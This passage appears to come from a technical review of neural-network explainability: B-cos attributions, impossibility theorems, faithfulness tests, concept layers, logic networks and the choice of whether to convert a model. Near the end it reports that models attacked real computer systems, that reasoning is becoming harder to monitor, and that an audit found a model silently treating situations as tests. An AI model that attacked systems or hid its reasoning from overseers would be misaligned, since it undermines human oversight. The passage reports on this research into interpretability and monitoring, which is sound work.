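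B-cos attributions add up exactly to the output, but they need not predict what happens when the input changes. In the earlier example, a B-cos unit with weight (1, 0) and B = 2 outputs 1.8 for the input (3, 4), and the attributions assign all of it to the first number. Yet deleting the second number raises the output to 3, and doubling it to 8 lowers the output to 1.05. The second number's attribution is always zero, even though it affects the output through the cosine.

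Other methods divide up the same output differently:

| Method | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos explanation, W(x)x | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary gradient × input | 2.95 | −1.15 | 1.8 |
| Shapley values | 2.4 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| Fall in output when the number is deleted | 1.8 | −1.2 | 0.6 |

The three attribution methods are all complete for this unit, so we can't use completeness to decide which one is right. The deletion effects add up to 0.6, while the output is 1.8, because the effect of each number depends on the other. No attributions could therefore match the deletion effects and also add up to the output.

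*SIC* (2025) presents an image classifier with B-cos layers and a proof that B-cos explanations satisfy six standard axioms. One of these, sensitivity, requires a nonzero attribution for any feature that changes the output when it alone changes. The proof holds the weights W(x) fixed while the feature changes, but these weights depend on the input. For example, a B-cos unit whose first input is 3 can have W(x) = (0.6, 0), and deleting its second input can change W(x) to (1, 0). The second input then has zero attribution even though deleting it raises the output from 1.8 to 3, which violates the axiom.

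The proof that two networks with identical outputs must have identical attributions has a similar gap. Suppose a network multiplies two input numbers. Either number can be treated as the weight on the other. For the input (2, 3), the output is 6 both ways, but one version attributes all of it to the first number and the other attributes all of it to the second. Attention also multiplies two things that both depend on the input, the attention weights and the vectors they weight, so holding the attention weights fixed is a convention that attributes the output to the vectors.

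Defenders of B-cos networks can reply that W(x) is exact. Arya and colleagues call the explanations "faithful by design" because the network's output for a given input equals W(x) multiplied by that input. Groß and colleagues add that the matrix has "genuine interpretive content beyond formal exactness" because its entries reflect how well the weights align with the input.

For aligned units, the attributions better match what happens when someone deletes part of the input. With the weight (0.6, 0.8), the input (3, 4) is perfectly aligned. The output is 5, and the attributions are 1.8 and 3.2. Deleting the first number lowers the output by 2.44, and deleting the second lowers it by 3.92. These drops differ from the attributions but rank the two numbers in the same order, as they always do for a single unit whose input points exactly along its weight. The counterexample therefore applies mainly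 to poorly aligned units, which alignment pressure is meant to suppress.

"Faithful by design" accurately describes the arithmetic. But a reader could easily take it to mean that removing the highest-scoring patch would change the decision most, and the design doesn't guarantee that.

### Impossibility results

The conflict extends beyond B-cos networks. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The paper proves that, for models about as flexible as neural networks, a person relying on such attributions can't in general do better than random guessing at questions such as whether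 increasing a feature would increase the output.

The basic problem is that a complete method can give an input the same attribution in two models that respond differently to small changes in it. Suppose each model has one input, with a value of 2 and a baseline of 0. A complete method must give that input an attribution equal to the output at 2 minus the output at 0. If the first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 2, the attribution is 2. If the second model's output rises from 0 to 3 when the input is 1, then falls to 2 when the input is 2, the attribution is also 2. But increasing the input slightly above 2 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

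Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical trial analysis that assumed eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on patients' survival. Their theorem shows that this inference is unsafe. They don't state it for W(x)x, which exists only for dynamic linear networks, but the unit with weight (1, 0) shows that there, too, an input with a zero contribution can still influence the output.

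One recommended approach is to define the question first and then answer it by running the model many times. For example, to find out whether a network relies on a watermark in X-ray images, a tester can remove the watermark from many images and count how many predictions change. This test works equally well on the original and the converted network.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry almost the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Lean, a proof checker, has verified the proof. A ranking is complete here, roughly, if it puts every pair of features in order. Two equally good models may rank a pair of correlated features in opposite orders. A single ranking can't follow both, so it must either misrepresent one model or leave the pair undecided.

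The theorem applies to any type of model, and it matters for conversion because fine-tuning produces a new model. If the original relied on a bird's beak and the converted network relies on its head, both explanations could be correct. Repeating the conversion with a different random seed would show which parts of the explanations are stable.

### Randomisation tests

A less demanding test checks whether an explanation depends on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of trained networks. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the maps are the same for both networks, they can't show how images relate to their labels.

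Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients both multiply the input by a set of weights. After randomisation, their maps still showed the shape of the bird or the digit because the input was one of the two factors, but the signs of the attributions no longer matched. In B-cos networks, W(x)x also multiplies the input by weights, so a recognisable object in a B-cos map is weak evidence of what the network learned. A tester should compare the signed attributions before and after randomisation as well as the pictures.

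The same caution applies to the images Arya and colleagues use to illustrate that, after one epoch of fine-tuning, a converted network's explanations resemble those of a B-cos network. Their GridPG scores for fully fine-tuned networks are better evidence.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of a randomisation test depends on the task. Each of its images contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backprop, which failed the 2018 tests, passed on these tasks, as did plain gradients. The results probably differ because a photograph often has one main object, which a saliency map may outline whether or not the network has learned anything. A single pass or failure is therefore weak evidence about an explanation method. The two-object design is useful for testing a conversion because the tester knows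 which object should matter.

### What localisation scores leave out

Conversion raised the GridPG score of W(x)x by 33 to 71 percentage points across the architectures that Arya and colleagues tested. They used 3 × 3 grids for convolutional networks and 2 × 2 grids for vision transformers, so the scores of the two groups aren't directly comparable.

GridPG measures whether an explanation separates evidence for different classes, but not how a network recognises an object within one tile. An explanation that shaded the whole dog tile evenly would score 100%, and so would one that marked only the grass under the dog. The score doesn't include negative attribution. It also doesn't measure which properties of the dog mattered, which the concepts in *FaCT* are meant to show.

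Arya and colleagues tested the converted CLIP's explanations on photographs from the VOC dataset with the energy-based pointing game (EPG), which measures how much of the positive attribution falls inside a box around the object. This avoids artificial grids but introduces another bias, because if a network recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate map will mark the water and score badly. The EPG score also rose with the cosᵖ weighting, which leaves the encoder unchanged.

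### What deletion scores depend on

Deletion scores, such as comprehensiveness, come closer to the network's behaviour, but something has to take the place of the removed parts.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using replacements that included zeros, average values, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. They proved that this happens even for linear models. Suppose a model computes x₁ + 3x₂ for the input (4, 1). Replacing each number with zero changes the output by 4 and 3, so the first number looks more important. Adding noise that averages 0.5 changes the output by 0.5 and 1.5 on average, so the second number looks more important. Methods that rank by weight times input therefore score better with zeros, and methods that rank by weight alone score better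 with noise.

The reverse test, called insertion, starts from an empty image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. Its rankings were more stable, but 80% of the score came from images very unlike the training data. Picard and colleagues suspect that insertion rewards methods for quickly restoring a normal-looking image.

Replacing a pixel with zeros has a different meaning in a B-cos network depending on whether its six colour channels (r, g, b, 1−r, 1−g, 1−b) are normalised. In a network trained on unnormalised values, six zeros represent an impossible colour, since r and 1−r always add up to 1. In a converted network with normalised input, they represent the average colour of the dataset.

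Deletion scores are also hard to compare between an original and a converted network because, as Hesse and colleagues note, a change in calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) can change the score by itself. Suppose deleting a word lowers one model's class score from 4 to 2, so the sigmoid probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88. A second model uses the words identically, but all its scores are half as large. Deleting the same word lowers its class score from 2 to 1 and its probability from 0.88 to 0.73, so its comprehensiveness, the drop in probability, is 15 percentage points instead of 10. This effect may explain some of the comprehensiveness gains that Wang and colleagues report, because they measure drops in probability in two different models. They acknowledge that such metrics may not fully capture faithfulness.

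Some newer "soft" tests keep each token at random with a probability equal to its attribution, so their results also depend on how an explanation spreads its scores. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, showed that these tests favor explanations with high average scores, because the tests then keep more of the text. On film reviews, random attributions kept 80 words on average and scored 0.132 on soft sufficiency, where higher is better. The gradient-based method DeepLIFT kept 20 words and scored 0.087.

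Their correction raises every attribution to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of the words. Suppose one method gives four words the scores 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. The first keeps 1.2 words on average and the second keeps 3. With α ≈ 4.6, the second method's scores become 0.62, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.19, so it also keeps 1.2 words on average.

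After the correction, no method was clearly best on sufficiency, and most beat random attributions only when more than about half of the words remained. Huang and Chan's own attribution method had the best average corrected comprehensiveness score, but they warn that it may do worse on tests that depend on the order of the top few words. Wang and colleagues mask the same percentage of tokens for every method, so their comparison avoids the bias from unequal retention.

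### Independent tests of B-cos explanations

Hesse and colleagues, who didn't develop B-cos networks, ran the most direct test of whether attributions predict the effect of deleting parts of an image. They divided each ImageNet image into 16 patches, deleted the patches one at a time, and recorded how far the score of the correct class fell. They then ranked the patches by this fall and by their total attribution, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and random attributions would give about 0.

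To keep the holes from disrupting the networks' predictions, they first fine-tuned each network for 30 epochs with a random patch missing from half of the training images. This made the test much less sensitive to what filled the holes. The rankings of the methods with zeros, random values and blurred patches as the filling had correlations of 0.96 or more with one another.

| Network and explanation | Rank correlation | Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) |
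|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, gradient × input | 0.07 | 76.9 |
| ResNet-50, GradCAM | 0.24 | 76.9 |
| ResNet-50, best version of Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 76.9 |
| B-cos ResNet-50, its own explanation | 0.31 | 75.8 |
| BagNet-33, its own explanation | 0.80 | 68.4 |

The B-cos explanation beat every post-hoc method on the ordinary ResNet-50, but a correlation of 0.31 is modest for an explanation that adds up exactly. BagNet does far better because it classifies small regions of the image separately and then averages the results, so removing one region hardly affects the evidence from the others. However, this design gives up more than seven points of accuracy. The gap in correlation fits the argument about interactions, since completeness is not enough when the effect of one part of an image depends on the others.

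This B-cos network was trained from scratch, and nobody appears to have published the same test for a converted one. Deleting patches one at a time also can't show how combinations of patches matter.

The same three researchers had earlier tested a B-cos network in *FunnyBirds* (2023), a set of computer-generated birds whose species depend on five parts, such as the beak and the tail. Because the images are synthetic, a tester can remove a part without leaving a hole. The B-cos network had better explanations overall than the other methods on the same architecture, but was slightly more sensitive to background objects. All the methods were weak at ranking the parts by importance. On the same test, the B-cos-based classifier in *SIC* scored 0.72 for this ranking, where 0.5 means no correlation. That score corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.44.

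No one seems to have published an adversarial test of B-cos explanations. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that barely visible changes to an image can alter post-hoc explanations almost arbitrarily while the network's output stays about the same. They traced this to the geometry of the network's function and proposed ways to make explanations more robust. Completeness would offer little protection, because it fixes only the total of the attributions, and an attacker could redistribute that total over the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image.

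### What human ratings measure

Human ratings mostly measure how plausible an explanation seems, because a rater who sees only the text, the prediction and the highlighted words can't know which words the model used. So if a model relies on a bad clue, an accurate explanation should get a low rating. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake saliency maps from a network trained on random labels for legitimate ones.

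All the raters in the human study of B-cos language models were students of computer science or computational linguistics, so people without that training might rate the explanations differently.

### A checklist for converters

1. Fine-tune an unconverted copy of the original for the same number of steps, and use it as a control.
2. Count how often the converted network and the control each match the original's predictions, overall and for each class or group of people.
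3. Check that the attributions add up to the class score, apart from rounding error.
4. Randomise the converted network's weights and confirm that the signed attributions change.
5. Delete patches or tokens one at a time, with at least two kinds of replacement, and compare the effects with the attributions.
6. Compare localisation scores with those of the original's own W(x)x and of a strong post-hoc method.
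7. Repeat the conversion with another random seed and see which explanations stay the same.
8. For a concept layer, train a second one with random concepts as a control.
9. If a particular feature matters, such as a watermark or a word for an ethnic group, change it directly and run both networks.

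## Deciding whether to convert, train anew or explain the network as it is

The owner of a neural network who needs explanations can convert it, leave it unchanged and apply post-hoc methods, train a new network that is interpretable from the start, or replace it with a much simpler model. The choice depends mostly on which decisions need explaining and who can retrain the network.

### Training an interpretable model from the start

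The best-known argument for building interpretable models is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that people in areas such as criminal justice and medicine should use models they can read instead of explaining black boxes, by which she means models too complicated or too secret for anyone to follow.

Rudin's main objection is to explanations that come from a second, simpler model fitted to the first one's predictions. The second model can't match the first everywhere, because then it could replace the first. If the two agree on 90% of cases, about one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user doesn't know which. The second model can also match the first for the wrong reasons. US courts use a proprietary program called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear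 model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history, and Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend on race only through those correlations.

Some of her other objections apply even when the explanation is correct. For example, the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" can look almost the same for one photograph, so they don't explain why the network chose one label over the other. Judges who can't see inside a model may also not realise what it leaves out. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, so the judge has to consider that separately. It also uses more than 130 facts about each person. If 1% of the entries contain a typing error, about 73% of the forms will have at least one.

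Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Three simple rules based on age and the number of past crimes predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and the team gained more from reading the results and correcting the data than from the choice of algorithm. Her evidence is strongest for tables whose columns have obvious meanings. For images, she claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

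Rudin's objection to explaining a network with a second model applies to a converted network if the original keeps making the decisions, but not if the converted network takes over, because the explanations then come from the model that decides.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested in *Concept Bottleneck Models* whether a network learns human concepts without being trained on them. They fitted linear probes to ordinary networks and compared the probes with bottlenecks trained on concept labels. The tasks were grading arthritis in knee X-rays, with ten clinical findings such as bone spurs as the concepts, and identifying 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour.

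| Measure (lower is better) | Bottleneck trained on concepts | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the X-ray findings | 0.53–0.54 | 0.68 (probe) |
| Wrong attributes per bird, out of 112 | 3.5–3.8 | 10.4 (probe) |
| Error on the arthritis grade | 0.42–0.44 | 0.44 |
| Wrong bird species (%) | 19.9–24.3 | 17.5 |

The bird result is surprising because every bird of a species had the same concept labels. The ordinary network was the best at naming the species, so in principle it had the information to work out the attributes. The probe still got about 10 of them wrong, which suggests that the network held the information in a form that a linear layer couldn't fully extract. A concept layer on a frozen backbone is also usually linear, so it probably predicts concepts less accurately than a network trained on them.

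This is a reason to train the backbone on concepts, but not to start from random weights. Koh and colleagues built their bottlenecks by fine-tuning pretrained image networks, and anyone with concept labels for the task images can do the same. The labels are the expensive part, since radiologists had to grade the findings on the X-rays.

### Steerling-8B and the cost of building concepts in

Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models. Besides the problems with probes and missing inputs, they give four reasons why explanations of a finished model come without guarantees:

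- On some tests, random sparse autoencoders do as well as trained ones.
- Gradients measure the effect of a tiny change, but people usually want to know what would happen without a word.
- The reasoning that a model writes out need not match the computation that produced its answer.
- Two models with the same accuracy can give contradictory attributions for the same input.

To reduce the last problem, Madsen and colleagues fix the list of concepts and the way to represent a missing token before training. Different runs still produce different weights, but their explanations use the same terms.

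They followed this plan with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights presented in August 2026. No existing concept list was large enough, so they had a language model tag 44 million passages of text and grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained a smaller model to label the whole training set of 1.2 trillion tokens. The concept layer sits just before the output scores. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in masked tokens, so masking a word to measure its effect gives the model the kind of input it was trained on.

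To measure how much the concept layer hurts performance, the team trained small language models with and without it, using amounts of computation that ranged over three orders of magnitude. For models that predict the next token, ten times as much computation lowered the loss by about 13% without the concept layer and 15% with it. For models like Steerling-8B, it lowered the loss by about 11% without the layer and 15% with it. The layer handicapped the smallest models most, because it made up about 89% of their 10 million weights, compared with about 4% at 8 billion weights. The faster improvement with the layer therefore doesn't mean that concepts help a model learn. The results support the team's claim that the layer reduces performance only slightly and that the reduction doesn't grow with scale.

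Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The comparison doesn't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance, because the other models also differ in training data and design. Some of the gap may come from Steerling-8B using less computation.

On average, concepts contributed 87.6% of the size of a token's score, and a remainder contributed the rest. The 87.6% includes contributions from roughly 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model learned by itself, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction a person could trace to named concepts. Removing the remainder would have raised the figure to 100%, but the team kept it because the model was much less capable without it.

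Training Steerling-8B took 320 GPUs about 21 days, or about 161,000 GPU-hours. Removing the normalisation layers from GPT-2 XL, which has about a fifth as many weights, took 26 GPU-hours. Training a new design also brings new mistakes. Halfway through the run, Steerling-8B's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, began to fall and eventually lost about a quarter of its peak value. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to a training schedule that masked too many tokens. A late version also didn't respond reliably when they tried to steer it by changing its concepts, because the training had never included such changes. They then trained it on another 150 billion tokens, with more code and mathematics.

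Madsen and colleagues note that one part of this recipe, masking random tokens during fine-tuning, also trains a model to handle missing tokens. Conversion usually involves fine-tuning anyway, so adding masking to the same run could make deletion tests more trustworthy.

### Replacing the network with a logic network

For tabular data, where Rudin's argument is strongest, a trained network can still be useful as a teacher for a simpler model. In *distillation*, the simpler model learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (Suh and Jha, 2026) uses this method to train networks made of logical operations.

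A logic network first turns the inputs into yes-or-no answers, such as whether a person is under 25. Each unit then applies an operation such as AND or OR to two answers from earlier layers. In the last layer, each class has its own group of units, and the class's score is the number of units in that group that output "yes". If seven units output "yes" for "will repay" and three for "will default", the network predicts "will repay", and a user can trace each of those outputs back to the inputs.

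Logic networks are hard to train because training replaces each yes-or-no choice with a smooth approximation, and the error signal weakens as it passes back through the layers. They are less accurate than ordinary neural networks on several datasets, and making them larger doesn't reliably help.

Distillation gives a richer error signal than the labels do. Suppose the teacher gives three classes the scores 4, 2 and 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Dividing the scores by a "temperature" of 4 first gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, which shows more clearly that the teacher ranks the second class above the third. The label says only that the first class is correct. The training loss is

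α × T² × KL + (1 − α) × CE

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's softened probabilities and the student's, CE is the ordinary loss on the labels, T is the temperature, and α sets the balance between KL and CE. The user discards the teacher after training, so the logic network is as fast and as readable as one trained without it.

On 20 public tabular datasets, distillation raised accuracy (averaged over the classes) by up to 15%, and some students beat their teachers. But the gain varied across datasets, so no single figure describes how much accuracy is lost by replacing a network. Suh and Jha also deliberately enlarged each teacher until it beat the ordinary logic network on validation data. Someone considering this option should train a logic network with and without distillation and compare both with the original network.

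A logic network becomes harder to read as it grows. Rudin cites the estimate that people can handle about seven things at once, and a network with thousands of gates far exceeds that, even though each gate is simple.

### Leaving the network unchanged

Outsiders can rarely choose among these options for the most capable models, because the developers don't release the weights. Even invited inspectors get limited access. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. The company's list of what they may use, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), includes saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The assessors can use these to inspect and test the models, but the list does not include retraining.

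Developers can convert their own models by retraining them, but they would then have to repeat any safety tests they ran on the original. Probes and other tools built on the original's activations might also stop working.

Investigating an incident requires the original model, because the explanation often depends on what was going on inside the model when it acted. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team helps find out why models did things like attack real computer systems.

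Lindsey's December 2026 update also explains why the team no longer aims for a complete account of how models work by breaking them into interpretable components. That has proven difficult, and the team now prefers research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving more tractable, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

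This is urgent partly because reading what models write is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers similarly moved away from complete explanations a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

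Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one way to translate activations into text. They train two copies of the model they want to explain. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training favours descriptions that carry more of the activation's information, because the second copy can't restore anything important that the description leaves out.

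In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents without it.

The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods. The tool leaves the original model unchanged, but it may take a lot of compute because it requires training two more models of the same size.

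Unmodified networks may also be easier to understand than researchers assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that earlier researchers mistook ordinary generalisation for arbitrary mixing of concepts. He tentatively estimates that roughly 90% of the "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative outputs, counted separately) in Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, have one main job. He also retrained InceptionV1, an image classifier with an almost unreadable last layer, using newer design features meant to help deep layers learn. Nearly all the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret, at the same size and with the same data. If that holds more widely, ordinary improvements in architecture already provide some of the readability that conversion is supposed to add.

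Cammarata, who works for the interpretability company Goodfire, calls his essay a working hypothesis. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects in the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, since neurons might have other effects in combination. Being able to read a neuron also doesn't reveal how much each word contributed to a particular decision, which B-cos conversion is meant to show.

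### The scale that conversion has reached

Conversion makes most sense when the owner has the weights, wants an explanation for every future decision, and can test the network again afterwards. But researchers have tried it only on fairly small networks:

| Kind of conversion | Largest network tried | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos layers in an image encoder | SigLIP2 ViT-so400m | About 400 million |
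| Codebooks | A 24-layer language model | 410 million |
| B-cos layers in a language model | Llama-3.2-1B | About 1 billion |
| Removing normalisation | GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion |
| Shrinking one circuit at a time | Eight language models | Up to 4 billion |
| Sparse attention | OLMo-7B | About 7 billion |

Cammarata says his results hold for unmodified models with up to trillions of weights, more than a hundred times as many as OLMo-7B. The kind of conversion matters as much as the size, because the sparse attention in the largest converted model doesn't by itself explain individual answers. Gao and colleagues consider it an open question how codebooks behave in larger models.

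Most tests of converted language models also cover a narrow range of tasks, such as classifying texts, predicting the next token, or small behaviours like copying a name. Tasks that combine information from many parts of a long text are untested. Nobody appears to have published a conversion of a model that works as an agent, or checked whether a converted chatbot still refuses dangerous requests. Refusals are worth testing separately because they are rare in ordinary text, so a model could lose them with little change in its average loss.

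### Options by purpose, budget, data and tolerated loss

The accuracy losses below come from published experiments, mostly on small or medium-sized networks. They are useful for initial planning, but a trial on the user's own task is more reliable.

| Purpose | Budget | Data | Loss to tolerate | Option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain past decisions or investigate an incident | Seconds per explanation, or enough to train extra models | The inputs in question | None | Leave unchanged |
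| Score pixels or words in every future decision | Hours to days of fine-tuning | The task's training data, or unlabelled images for an encoder | Usually 0–4 points of accuracy | Convert to B-cos |
| Show roughly which concepts matter | Training a few small layers | Concept names or example images | 2–5 points, more if the concepts fit badly | Add a concept layer to the frozen network |
| Let experts check and correct concepts | Fine-tuning the whole network | Concept labels for the task's own images | None on X-rays, 2–7 points on birds | Fine-tune on concepts |
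| Study how a language model works | From a few GPU-hours to weeks | Ordinary text | Perplexity 1–7% higher | Convert by simplifying attention or normalisation |
| Build a new text generator with named concepts | About 161,000 GPU-hours for 8 billion weights | Over a trillion labelled tokens | About 10% on benchmarks | Train anew |
| Make decisions from a table of facts | Small | A labelled table | Often little, but varies by dataset | Replace with simple rules or a logic network |
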